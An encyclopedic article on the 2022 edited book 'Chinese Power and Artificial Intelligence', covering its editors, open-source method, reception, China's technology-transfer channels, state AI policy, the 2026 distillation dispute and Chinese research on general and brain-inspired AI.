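# "Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), edited by William C. Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang

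## The book, its authors, its method and its reception

*Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence: Perspectives and Challenges* (2022) contains fifteen chapters on the sources of China's strength in artificial intelligence (AI), how the state uses the technology, and the risks it carries. William C. Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, both of Georgetown University in Washington, edited the book. Routledge published it on 29 July 2022 but gave it a copyright date of 2023, so citations carry either year. It has about 300 pages and fifteen authors, and draws mainly on Chinese-language sources.

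The book has fifteen chapters in five parts of three. Part I, on the foundations of Chinese AI power, covers state plans and funding, the companies, and support from abroad. Part II compares China with the rest of the world, with chapters on the search for talent, the academic literature, and the country's advantages and weaknesses. Part III covers AI's effects on neuroscience, biology and quantum computing. Part IV, "AI in the shadows", covers the armed forces, cyber and influence operations, and surveillance. Part V is about hazards and safety, and the book ends with recommendations for encouraging AI's healthy development in China and preparing other countries to engage with it. Hannas and Chang wrote four of the chapters: those on foreign support and technology transfer and on neuroscience, and two of the three on hazards.

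### The editors and their institution

William Hannas came to the subject from intelligence work. According to his CSET biography, he started out on submarines and as a cryptanalyst of foreign ciphers. He later taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the Open Source Enterprise of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and he rose to the agency's Senior Intelligence Service. In October 2023 he told a congressional panel that he had built a CIA programme to track China's technology transfers (The Washington Times, 2023). These transfers bring foreign knowledge, people or products into China by legal, illegal or ambiguous means. They have been his main subject for years, and he was lead author of *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013).

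Huey-Meei Chang trained as a statistician and worked as a data analyst at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. After emigrating to the United States, she spent twelve years teaching government agencies how to analyse Chinese-language documents, according to her CSET biography. She now specialises in Chinese science and technology.

Hannas and Chang both work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service established in January 2019. CSET studies the security effects of AI, advanced computing and biotechnology and writes for policymakers. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, which develops new technology for US intelligence agencies, according to The Cipher Brief's profile of him. The book therefore comes from a setting close to the US government, which helps to explain its skilled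 use of Chinese documents and probably also why it treats China's progress mainly as a challenge that other countries must prepare for.

### The 2017 plan

Much of the book's argument depends on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council (the national cabinet) released in July 2017. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes a translation in which the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition". The plan sets targets for AI and related industries, and its main aim is to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030.

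*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest open account of how the editors read the plan. It is a CSET report, published in the same month as the book, which it cites repeatedly. Hannas, Chang and colleagues concede that the plan is "aspirational", but they think that the Communist Party, the government, universities and companies spent the following five years acting on it, in basic research as well as in applications, where China already had a good record. They single out three fields named in the plan: conventional computational AI, AI modelled on the brain, and brain-computer interfaces. All three bear on what they call general AI, meaning broadly capable software that can handle new situations on its own.

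Hannas and colleagues give as much weight to a second aim in the plan, the "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), as to the 2030 date. In business the phrase usually means the head start that the first firm in a market gets, but they take it to imply something stronger for AI. If AI can one day produce better versions of itself, the country that gets there first could pull steadily further ahead, and those behind might never catch up. This is an inference about how the technology will develop, and the 2030 target does not depend on it. China could become the leading AI power by most measures and still have rivals close behind. The case for alarm relies on the self-reinforcing lead, while most of the evidence concerns ordinary progress.

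Hannas had not softened his view by July 2024, when he called the 2030 aim "credible" in an interview about the book, published in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence* (Kuo 2024). He cited the volume and quality of Chinese research, the scale of state and private investment, the teaching of AI at every level of education and an "unmatched ability to field applications". He also noted that AI ranks first among the "frontier industries" in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025.

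### Reading Chinese open sources

The book's claim to fill a gap rests on its use of open sources, which are documents that anyone may obtain. Here they are mostly Chinese-language government plans, journal articles, institutional websites and job notices. Hannas and colleagues insist that nobody can track Chinese science without reading Chinese. Most of the good material, they write, is behind what frustrated analysts call the "soft encryption" of the script. A sceptical reader who knows Chinese can also look up the same documents, which would not be possible with secret intelligence.

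The companion report starts with a list of about thirty Chinese organisations, chosen for their standing, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent. It then adds people from three other sources: Chinese speakers at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) from 2009 onwards, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, whose affiliations were confirmed by email domain, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese academic journals. An analyst can use the resulting database of organisations and people to draw networks of location, co-authorship and citation.

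Such a database is good at establishing who works where, with whom, on what, and for what declared purpose. The report's successful example is Xiamen University, where the AI pioneer Hugo de Garis ran an "artificial brain" project that ended in 2011. The researcher Seth Baum dropped it from his 2017 survey of the world's AGI programmes. When Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, they found a revived Institute of Artificial Intelligence with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had called solving AI systems' tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones "key to AGI". The university's researchers had written 93 papers with colleagues at Tencent and 46 with colleagues at Huawei, two of the country's biggest technology companies. The number of papers on AGI themes had fallen after the old project closed and then recovered.

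The report acknowledges that the co-authored papers show "the existence of collaboration networks only", and it found no active flagship programme. It nevertheless judges that Xiamen was moving back towards AGI research, "if it ever left it". That is plausible, but the supporting list is broad. It counts machine vision and pattern recognition as precursors of AGI, and many AI departments worldwide work on both, so almost any large Chinese university would look like an AGI developer. The statements by named scientists are better evidence, since they at least record an intention.

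Hannas and colleagues admit that they followed Chinese AI for years and overlooked Wuhan. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese institutions by their output of AI papers in domestic journals and found Wuhan University's School of Information Management in second place for 2020, with 1,249 papers. It had been first in 2015. Volume is a crude measure, and a school of information management may well publish a lot that has little to do with building more capable AI. But they had already come across a plainer clue while compiling research grants for projects joining AI and brain science, a grant of about $10.2 million to a professor at another Wuhan university. The average for such projects was under $120,000, and they set the grant aside as an outlier.

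They also missed two developments in the city in May 2021. A large AI computing centre opened, and Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". None of this was secret, but nobody was looking at Wuhan, and the authors ask what else they and other observers may be overlooking.

Secret work is a harder problem. The companion report lists the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research among its warning signs, since it may mean that a project has become secret. It may also mean that funding ran out, and public documents will seldom show which explanation is right. Readers can also mistake publicity for real work, because institutions have reasons to advertise ambitions that they are not seriously pursuing.

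The same grant tables list 69 awards in 2018, worth about $8.1 million. This figure is closer to a minimum than a total, because the data were incomplete, the two largest awards were left out as anomalies, and local authorities typically match such grants or top them up in other ways. A separate CSET study of Chinese military thinking on AI warns that high-level strategic plans "are poor indicators of AI development in practice" and that critics may dismiss them as "cheap talk", so it turns to writing by officers further down the hierarchy. Hannas and colleagues set out to record who is taking which steps. They do not claim to measure progress or to compare China's future capabilities with those of other nations, so other evidence is needed to show what those steps achieve.

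Hannas told Kuo that he and his co-authors "took our understanding of China's transfer practices and looked for AI examples", and that they found AI at every channel they had identified earlier, "without exception". This is a sound way to show that a practice extends to a new field, but it is less good at showing how much the practice matters, because a search for examples does not count the research that relied little on foreign help. In the same interview, Hannas makes the fair point that one should not disparage China's indigenous work and that the two approaches complement each other, but this method doesn't show how much each contributes.

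### Endorsements, reviews and citations

Routledge prints six endorsements of the book. Peter Mattis, a former deputy staff director of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China and co-author of a book on Chinese espionage, praises it as an "evidence-based benchmark" that future assessments should take into account. Michael Miklaucic of the Institute for National Strategic Studies, an American defence research institute, admires its mapping of China's AI organisations and finds its recommendations a useful starting point, "while not shocking". Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, values the gathering of experts to judge where the United States stands in a technology race. Didi Kirsten Tatlow of the German Council on Foreign Relations likes that the book sorts myth from fact and is readable. Assaf Orion, a retired Israeli general, and Jason Hsu, a former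 Taiwanese legislator, both call it essential reading. The six mostly praise the book's breadth and documentation, and none of them tests a particular finding.

Three of the six endorsements come from people with an earlier connection to the editors or their work. Tatlow and Hannas co-edited the book's predecessor, *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (Hannas and Tatlow 2021), which came out in 2020 and shares seven authors with the 2022 volume. Brown endorsed that book too. Miklaucic reviewed the companion report before publication, and its authors thank him and John Chen, who wrote the 2022 book's chapter on cyber operations, for a "substantive" critique. Helen Toner, who wrote the chapter on AI safeguards, was the report's "red teamer", assigned to attack its argument. None of this is improper, and reviewers of specialised work often know the authors. The other three endorsers, Orion,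 Hsu and Mattis, have no evident part in either book or in the report.

Routledge quotes no independent reviews on its page for the 2022 volume, though it quotes several for the predecessor. Andrew Nathan, in *Foreign Affairs*, called the earlier book "deeply researched and sophisticated", and a reviewer for the *Journal of Cyber Policy* recommended it to policymakers as a comprehensive guide to how the transfer system works. The most critical reviewer was D. Mitch in *Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries. Mitch recommended the book to graduate students and faculty but complained that each piece "reads as an intelligence brief", full of acronyms and often light on extended analysis, and that every contribution pushed towards recognition of a threat. These criticisms may also apply to the 2022 volume, which shares many authors with the earlier book and is similarly divided into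 specialist chapters, but they would need to be checked against the new text.

Most of the traceable citations come from the book's own contributors. The companion report cites the book's chapters, without arguing the points again, for the claims that state involvement in Chinese AI is "ubiquitous", that virtually all Chinese technology programmes benefit from foreign know-how, and that Chinese planners understand AI's uses in war. It also relies on the chapter on state plans for evidence of official support. Other citations present the book as a credential. For instance, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lists it in *Ngor Luong Bio* (2024) among the publications of Luong, who co-wrote the chapter on state plans.

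The editors' related work on how China uses open sources has drawn wider attention. In December 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* featured Hannas for his research with Chang on the estimated 100,000 analysts who scour foreign science for China, mostly in the United States (CSET, 2022). He made the same point to Congress the following year, calling the Chinese network "light-years ahead of us".

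## State direction, companies and foreign technology

The analysts whom Hannas described to Congress are part of a much larger effort to bring foreign technology into China, which Chang and Hannas cover in the book's third chapter. Their earlier open CSET report, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang 2019), sets out their evidence on AI and sorts the channels into legal, illegal and "extralegal". The legal ones include company purchases, joint research and enrolment at American universities, and the illegal ones espionage, computer intrusion and breach of contract. By "extralegal" they mean transfers through organisations that outsiders do not normally scrutinise, so nobody can know whether a given transfer is lawful.

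Hannas and Chang judge that the main practices behind AI transfers are not illegal, though many, "possibly most", go unmonitored outside China. They left espionage cases out of this unclassified study, so readers cannot tell from it how much spying adds. In *Untangling the Web* (2020), Imbrie and Fedasiuk likewise found that many of the transfer routes are legal or extralegal, and that Western intelligence agencies understand them poorly for that reason. Fedasiuk later co-wrote two chapters of Hannas and Chang's book.

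### The channels one by one

Hannas told Kuo in 2024 that every known channel served AI. He said that all the science ministry's transfer offices were doing some form of AI "outreach", every major talent programme was recruiting AI specialists, and most China-oriented professional associations abroad had signalled support. The examples in the 2019 report, which Hannas and Chang call representative rather than exhaustive, show more clearly what each channel involves.

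State transfer offices look for foreign experts and partners. One of them, the China International Talent Exchange Association, is nominally non-governmental but works under the State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs. It had branches in 45 places in China and ten offices abroad, and its website listed some 6,570 cases of foreign knowledge brought to China. Hannas and Chang cite three that involve AI, including human-computer interaction research from Iowa State University. Because the total covers every field, it indicates the scale of the transfer system but provides little information about AI.

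Talent programmes recruit scientists and engineers from abroad. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, founded in 2008, but there are hundreds more. Some programmes let recruits keep a job abroad and send information back to China. Hannas and Chang searched online for Thousand Talents recruits in AI and stopped at 100. The recruits came overwhelmingly from the United States and were typically university professors, some of whom had also received money from the US government. The sample shows what sort of person the plan attracted, but it can't be used to estimate the number of recruits because the search stopped at 100.

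Emily Weinstein and Jeffrey Stoff write about talent in the book's fourth chapter. CSET divides China's wider strategy into improving education at home, recruiting overseas Chinese and recruiting foreigners. Under one state plan that CSET has translated, Chinese companies, universities and institutes apply on behalf of the foreigners they want to hire. The state pays and sets the terms, but employers presumably have a good deal of influence over who comes.

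Overseas professional associations consist mostly of Chinese scientists and engineers living abroad. There are about two dozen major ones in the United States and about as many elsewhere. Hannas and Chang found that one group in Virginia had passed two AI projects to the city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019. They concede that the associations' attachment to China varies. Some are loose guilds, while others might have to register as foreign agents under American law. An engineer may join one just to meet colleagues, so membership is poor evidence of any individual's attachment to China.

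Inside China, transfer centres and parks for returning scholars turn foreign technology into products. The parks give start-ups subsidised space, and Hannas and Chang found AI or related firms in parks in more than twenty places. Each firm's intellectual property came from work done abroad, but it may well have belonged to the founder. The official notices inviting applications list the technologies wanted for the coming year. AI was eighth on the 2018 list and second on the 2019 list, the clearest sign in the report that the long-standing transfer system was shifting towards AI.

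Foreign firms' laboratories in China are harder to classify. Microsoft had run one in Beijing since 1998, Google opened an AI centre there in late 2017, and Amazon announced an AI institute in Shanghai in 2018. The companies wanted Chinese engineers and customers, and China expected them to share technology in return for access to its market. Hannas and Chang say they know of no way to measure which side gained more. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in turn opened laboratories in the United States, and the research firm CB Insights counted 641 Chinese investments worth $19 billion in US technology companies, mainly in AI and robotics, between 2012 and mid-2017.

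Universities worked with Chinese companies as well as with each other. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had "strategic cooperation agreements" with Princeton and with MIT's AI laboratory, and the retailer JD shared a laboratory with Stanford. Hannas and Chang cite figures from Tsinghua University showing that 53% of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors. *AI entanglements*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, counts nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers between 2017 and 2022. The word "transfer" doesn't fit much of this collaboration well, because both sides contribute to a joint paper and anyone can read it.

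Students are the last channel. Hannas and Chang give a "very rough" estimate of 2,600 to 3,500 Chinese nationals doing graduate or postdoctoral work related to AI in the United States, and warn that it could change tenfold as the field grows. They call the balance of risk and benefit "a mixed bag". They propose offering AI students a clear path to permanent residence and citizenship, which suggests that they don't see the students as mainly a danger.

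The list shows convincingly which channels exist. Several are clearly in heavy use, and the Chinese organisations involved state their purpose. But the list doesn't show how much each channel contributes, and Hannas and Chang say the data needed to work this out are lacking for joint papers and students.

### Companies, ministries and one strategy

Karen Sutter and Zachary Arnold call China's AI companies "hybrid players" in the title of the second chapter of Hannas and Chang's book. The phrase places them between the market and the state, and facts in the 2019 report fit that description. Baidu, known for internet search, took charge of a new national laboratory for deep learning in February 2017, and months later the science ministry set up a state laboratory under iFlytek. Yet Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also acted like other big technology investors, together investing in about 53% of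 China's 190 leading AI companies.

How far a hybrid company leans towards the state matters to foreign governments. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gives technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba called the report "completely false", and the newspaper could not verify the memo's claims, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute, and a company's hybrid character does not prove that it committed any particular act.

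The book's opening chapter, by Ngor Luong and Fedasiuk, covers state plans, research and funding. In the 2019 report, Hannas and Chang describe how a priority spreads. The State Council names a technology, ministries write policies for it, and outreach offices advertise for people. The theme then appears at conferences and in the minutes of Chinese groups abroad, usually with a reference to the original directive. Hannas and Chang could not normally trace a particular act of collection to the office that wanted it. They call much of the transfer network "disorganized and duplicative", mostly the result of ad hoc initiatives. Their summary describes the state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora as having responded "in lockstep", but the evidence they present supports the description of a disorganized network.

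Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University goes further in *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), denying that China has a single top-down AI strategy. Zeng argues that the national plan upgrades initiatives local governments had already begun, and that it is more like a political manifesto than a concrete policy, with mainly economic aims. Beijing presents AI as a matter of national security, but Zeng thinks it does so largely to mobilise local officials, companies and the public, and at some risk to the economic aims.

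Ian Forsyth, in his *Book Review* for the US Air Force's Air University, accepts that Chinese AI policy is many-sided and has strong economic motives, but not that Zeng has shown it to be disunited. Forsyth argues that evidence of a policy's local origins does not show who runs it now. The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad, also grew from provincial projects into a national one. A campaign to present AI as a security matter itself needs a central government to run it.

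Later evidence favours Forsyth. A 2026 study by RAND, an American research institute, describes China's techno-industrial policy under Xi Jinping as an increasingly centralised system linked to security and driven by finance. The study identifies 18 instruments through which the party-state sets priorities, finds money and disciplines companies and local governments. Local governments still have a lot of room for initiative. Trivium China's *Doing their own work well*, a recap of one week in November 2025, reports both a central ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres and a growing number of local governments subsidising data centres' electricity bills. Beijing sets the direction and increasingly enforces it, but China's policy is still some way from a single coordinated effort.

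### Research output and practical use

Two chapters assess China's position. Daniel Chou and Ashwin Acharya analyse its academic literature, and Arnold and Anna Puglisi draw up a "balance sheet" of advantages and challenges. According to the Tsinghua figures, China led the world in the number of AI papers from 2006 onwards. *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (CSET 2023) also reported a growing Chinese share of high-impact AI research.

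Hannas and Chang reject the idea that a country which borrows so much technology cannot innovate. They argue that large investment makes successes more likely, and that applying an innovation may matter more than having made it. Both arguments are good, but Hannas and Chang also rely on broad claims about Chinese and Western habits of thought. These claims add little and are drawn largely from books several decades old.

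Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that application matters more than invention but thinks China is poor at it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads to many industries and depends on further innovations in each of them. Electricity is the standard example. Ding studied past industrial revolutions and concludes that the countries that spread such technologies most widely came out ahead. The United States rose between 1870 and 1914 more because it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry than because of its inventions in electricity or chemicals. If this is right, counts of papers and breakthroughs are the wrong way to judge which country will come out ahead in AI.

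China does poorly on the measures Ding cites. It ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate, and in 2020 fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun to use data-based prediction to improve their business. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and one ministry put the shortage at five million. Censorship is a further difficulty, because a chatbot will produce text on any subject a user raises, including censored ones.

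This contradicts Hannas's view that China has an "unmatched" ability to field applications, though he and Ding may have different things in mind. Ding acknowledges that China has done very well with mobile payments and high-speed rail, and points out that other countries also struggle to get people to use AI seriously. Most of the statistics are old, and several measure general computer use. Consumer use of AI, at least, has since grown very fast. By early 2026 ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about 163 million monthly users and Alibaba's Qwen app had more than 100 million, according to the Asia Society.

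But Ding's argument is mainly about factories and offices, so the number of chatbot users doesn't settle it. In December 2025 Chinese ministries drew up a programme to bring AI into manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The programme suggests that the government does not think the gap has closed. Productivity growth, which slowed badly in the decade before 2018, will be a better test.

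### From biology to surveillance

Five chapters cover AI in particular fields, including biology (Puglisi and Chou) and quantum computing (Jonathan Ray). Beijing treats these subjects as related. Robinson (2025) quotes a speech in which Xi listed AI, quantum technology and biotechnology among the fields where China must speed up innovation.

Fedasiuk and Weinstein cover the armed forces. Earlier CSET research found the Chinese military buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance and target recognition. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of their authors thought China was still behind the United States and worried about poor military data, weak testing and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Bresnick warns that these authors may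 not know about the latest secret work. Even so, they were writing for Chinese colleagues and had little reason to play down China's strength.

John Chen's chapter is on cyber and influence operations. *Red Lines*, a 2026 assessment of seven leading Chinese developers, judges that Chinese AI systems "can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations". This finding is about the models' capabilities, not about who has used them. Dahlia Peterson writes on surveillance. In October 2019 the US government put 28 Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist over suspected human rights abuses in the Xinjiang region. Most were regional government bodies, but CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* notes that several were companies working on facial recognition and similar technology.

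### The distillation dispute of 2026

By 2026 the argument over technology transfer had moved to distillation, which is missing from the 2019 list of AI channels. In this method, developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They need only access to the teacher model, not a recruit, laboratory or returning scholar. Hannas and Chang had warned in general terms that a "diminished need for physical access" might make AI transfers harder to see.

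The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic complained first, saying early in 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on what they called "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that these companies took restricted capabilities in breach of the owners' terms and that this was the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

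China's commerce ministry answered the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports its argument that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that the United States wants to protect a monopoly. Borrowing does go both ways. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

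*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, provides the fullest evidence about distillation. Using much the same method as Hannas and Chang, the reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early case, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

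Beijing encourages distillation because small models are cheaper to run in factories, but the government papers contain no instruction to distil American ones. The US agencies allege only that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness falls well short of an order, and the allegation fits a state that sets a goal and lets companies decide how to meet it. If the policy works, it should also narrow the gap that Ding describes.

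Informed people disagree most about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress, and none of those cited here offered a measurement. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, an American security expert and critic of the practice, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

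The Shanghai case counts against the strongest version of the American claim, since the researchers were improving a large model that Alibaba had already built. But it was a small academic project, and the agencies allege something much larger. ByteDance is a more useful comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The company still has China's most popular chatbot, so distillation is evidently not essential to commercial success in China, although popularity is a loose guide to a model's ability. If the ban did slow ByteDance down, distillation saved its competitors time.

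Some on both sides doubt that the advantage will last. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers worried that Chinese developers who relied too heavily on distillation would stifle their own original work and have to wait for other people's breakthroughs.

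## General AI by several routes, and how to watch for it

Distillation only helps a developer follow a path that someone else has already taken. In chapters 7 and 13 of their book, Hannas and Chang discuss how China, by trying several paths at once, might reach broadly capable AI through one that its rivals are neglecting. Their companion report of July 2022 gives the details.

Hannas and colleagues call AI general if it copes with new situations on its own, and they say it "may, or may not, resemble human intelligence". They borrow definitions of intelligence from the technical literature, such as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, or to adapt with limited knowledge and resources. These definitions don't mention people, and they exclude any program that needs vast data and detailed instructions for every task, however well it performs.

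Hannas and colleagues object to the term "AGI" because it invites comparison with humans. Researchers usually define AGI by what humans can do, and the proposed tests use the same standard. Hannas and colleagues would not mind this if the human mind served only as one example of general problem-solving. But the term also suggests emotion, consciousness and morality, which a capable machine may not need. Developers might then pursue more than general AI requires, and foreign observers might overlook Chinese work that doesn't look human enough.

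This is sensible advice for an observer, but it leaves a great deal to watch. The four authors use "general AI" as a synonym for "advanced AI", and give GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as their example of the trend towards it. In that sense, much of the world's AI industry was already pursuing general AI.

### Five routes and three lists

Hannas and colleagues find five routes in the theoretical literature:

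- Study intelligent behaviour and write algorithms that imitate it. They put ordinary machine learning here.
- Reverse-engineer a brain, on the assumption that intelligence will emerge if the structure is right.
- Force intelligence to emerge by running algorithms fast enough to repeat the work that natural selection did over evolutionary history.
- Build an intelligence with no human model, and accept it as intelligent if it can achieve a wide range of goals.
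- Join brains to computers, for instance through tiny implanted chips, so that the two together achieve human goals.

Building non-human intelligence is an odd item on this list because it is a decision about what to count and includes no method. Neither it nor simulated evolution has its own category in the survey of China, which uses the 2017 plan's three fields (mainstream computing, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces) and profiles ten organisations in each. Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, counts as brain-inspired AI. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears twice, so the profiles cover 29 different organisations.

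Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is on the mainstream list. The city and provincial governments set it up in March 2018, and it worked with Huawei and Peking University on Pangu α, a language model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But its director, Gao Wen, was not confident that conventional methods would lead to general AI. In June 2019 the laboratory partnered with a national laboratory for brain-inspired AI in Hefei, so it was following two routes.

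The brain-inspired list includes the HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics, whose founder won the unusually large grant that the editors once set aside. Researchers there image very thin sections of mammal brains and combine the images into a three-dimensional atlas of neurons and their connections, from which they hope to extract principles for AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *China AI-Brain Research*, put the institute's budget at about $63 million over five years. They also report that by 2020 scientists had mapped only the 302 neurons of a roundworm and some 25,000 in a fly, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

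The clearest example of work on brain-computer interfaces is NeuraMatrix, a company that Tsinghua University incubated in 2019 and modeled on the American firm Neuralink. China had long experience with devices worn outside the skull, but Hannas and colleagues call this its first effort to build an implant. Most Chinese interface projects have stated medical aims, but NeuraMatrix openly proposed to increase the mental powers of healthy people.

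The same list, headed "major Chinese entities pursuing general AI", includes a centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai that aims to treat depression and similar illnesses. Describing that centre as pursuing general AI is a stretch. The three lists are a good guide to where the relevant skills are, but being listed is weak evidence that an organisation is trying to build general AI.

### The brain programme and its label

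China's government approved the China Brain Project in March 2016 as a fifteen-year programme. Its scientists describe the design as "one body, two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces thought, and the wings are work on treating brain disease and developing brain-inspired AI. The 2017 AI plan uses the word "brain" 27 times and devotes two of its eight areas of basic theory to the subject. Hannas and Chang point out in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), an article for the American defence journal PRISM, that the state made brain science a research priority in 2006, nine years before AI first appeared in a ministry-level notice.

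The 2020 study is the main source of numbers on the programme. Hannas and colleagues identified 30 institutes working mainly on brain-inspired AI, connectomics or brain-computer interfaces. They also searched a large database of Chinese journals and, from some 22,000 results, selected by hand a core set that included 561 papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019. The yearly count rose from 8 in 2010 to 58 in 2015 and 102 in 2016. They then assigned the papers' keywords to ten research problems, including vision, attention, episodic memory and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. They placed 352 of the 561 papers under at least one problem, and concluded that Chinese researchers were tackling the hard questions in the field.

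They also surveyed Chinese scientists in early 2020, writing to nearly 850 and getting 49 complete responses (5.8%). Of those who replied, 74% thought that brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, as did 83% of the specialists in the field (20 of 24). The sample is small, and those who replied may also have been keener on the subject than those who didn't, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think.

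Hannas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of brain-inspired AI, and this distinction is the best check on the paper count. In the "strong" kind, researchers describe real brain processes mathematically and run the descriptions on a computer. In the "weak" kind, they build a machine-learning system and liken its success to something the brain does. Hannas and colleagues say the strong kind is their main concern, but their ten problems don't isolate it. Ordinary AI researchers also work on vision, attention and planning, so a paper on recognising objects could qualify even if it owed nothing to neuroscience. The 352 papers therefore show what Chinese researchers were studying, but not which approach they took.

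The funding data have a similar weakness. Many grants that China's main science foundation filed under neuroscience-inspired AI turned out to be for ordinary AI or fitted none of the three fields. Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist and co-author of the study, wrote that the more provincial institutes were "happy to take the extra funding" in 2016 and carried on with what they had been doing. Some of that year's jump in papers may therefore be existing work under a new label. Wang also found a core of scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, who were committed to neuroscience-inspired AI. But Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American brain-research centre, told Wang and her co-authors that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain-mapping project had so far produced "only modest new scientific insights".

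The 2021 article drops most of this caution. Hannas and Chang repeat the counts of papers and institutes, but say that brain-inspired AI is "understood literally, not as metaphor". The 2022 report again distinguishes degrees of brain inspiration, which matters when counting institutions. It lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as brain-inspired, yet one of the academy's main achievements was Wudao 2.0, a very large model comparable to GPT-3. A count by label would assign that model to the wrong route.

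About 84% of the survey's respondents expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact than competing approaches over the five years to early 2025, but large language models had far more, in China as elsewhere. Hannas and Chang were more accurate in 2021, when they called it improbable that China would reach AGI through brain-inspired AI within five years. China clearly funds several routes, and *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds another: robots and drones that learn from the physical world. So far, though, the brain programme has not provided an alternative to large models.

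### What 通用人工智能 means

In 2022 the editors found support in the Chinese language for their preferred term, "general AI". In 通用人工智能, the word for "general" comes before "artificial intelligence", so the phrase need not suggest human general intelligence. After examining hundreds of documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI that might fall short of, match or exceed human ability.

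They later took nearly the opposite position. In a second interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang listed the supposed difference between the Chinese and English terms among the "myths and misinformation" about Chinese AI. They explained that the computer scientist Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the concept that Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team had by then studied thousands of documents and found the terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. This was partly a return to an earlier view, since a note to the 2021 article calls the phrase "the Chinese term for AGI". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also describes general AI as the point at which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks.

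The editors' research centre, CSET, has also published the other reading. A translator's note to its article *Song-Chun Zhu*, about a leading Chinese AI scientist, translates the phrase as "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system. The note refers readers to the editors' 2022 report, so it is hardly independent of their work.

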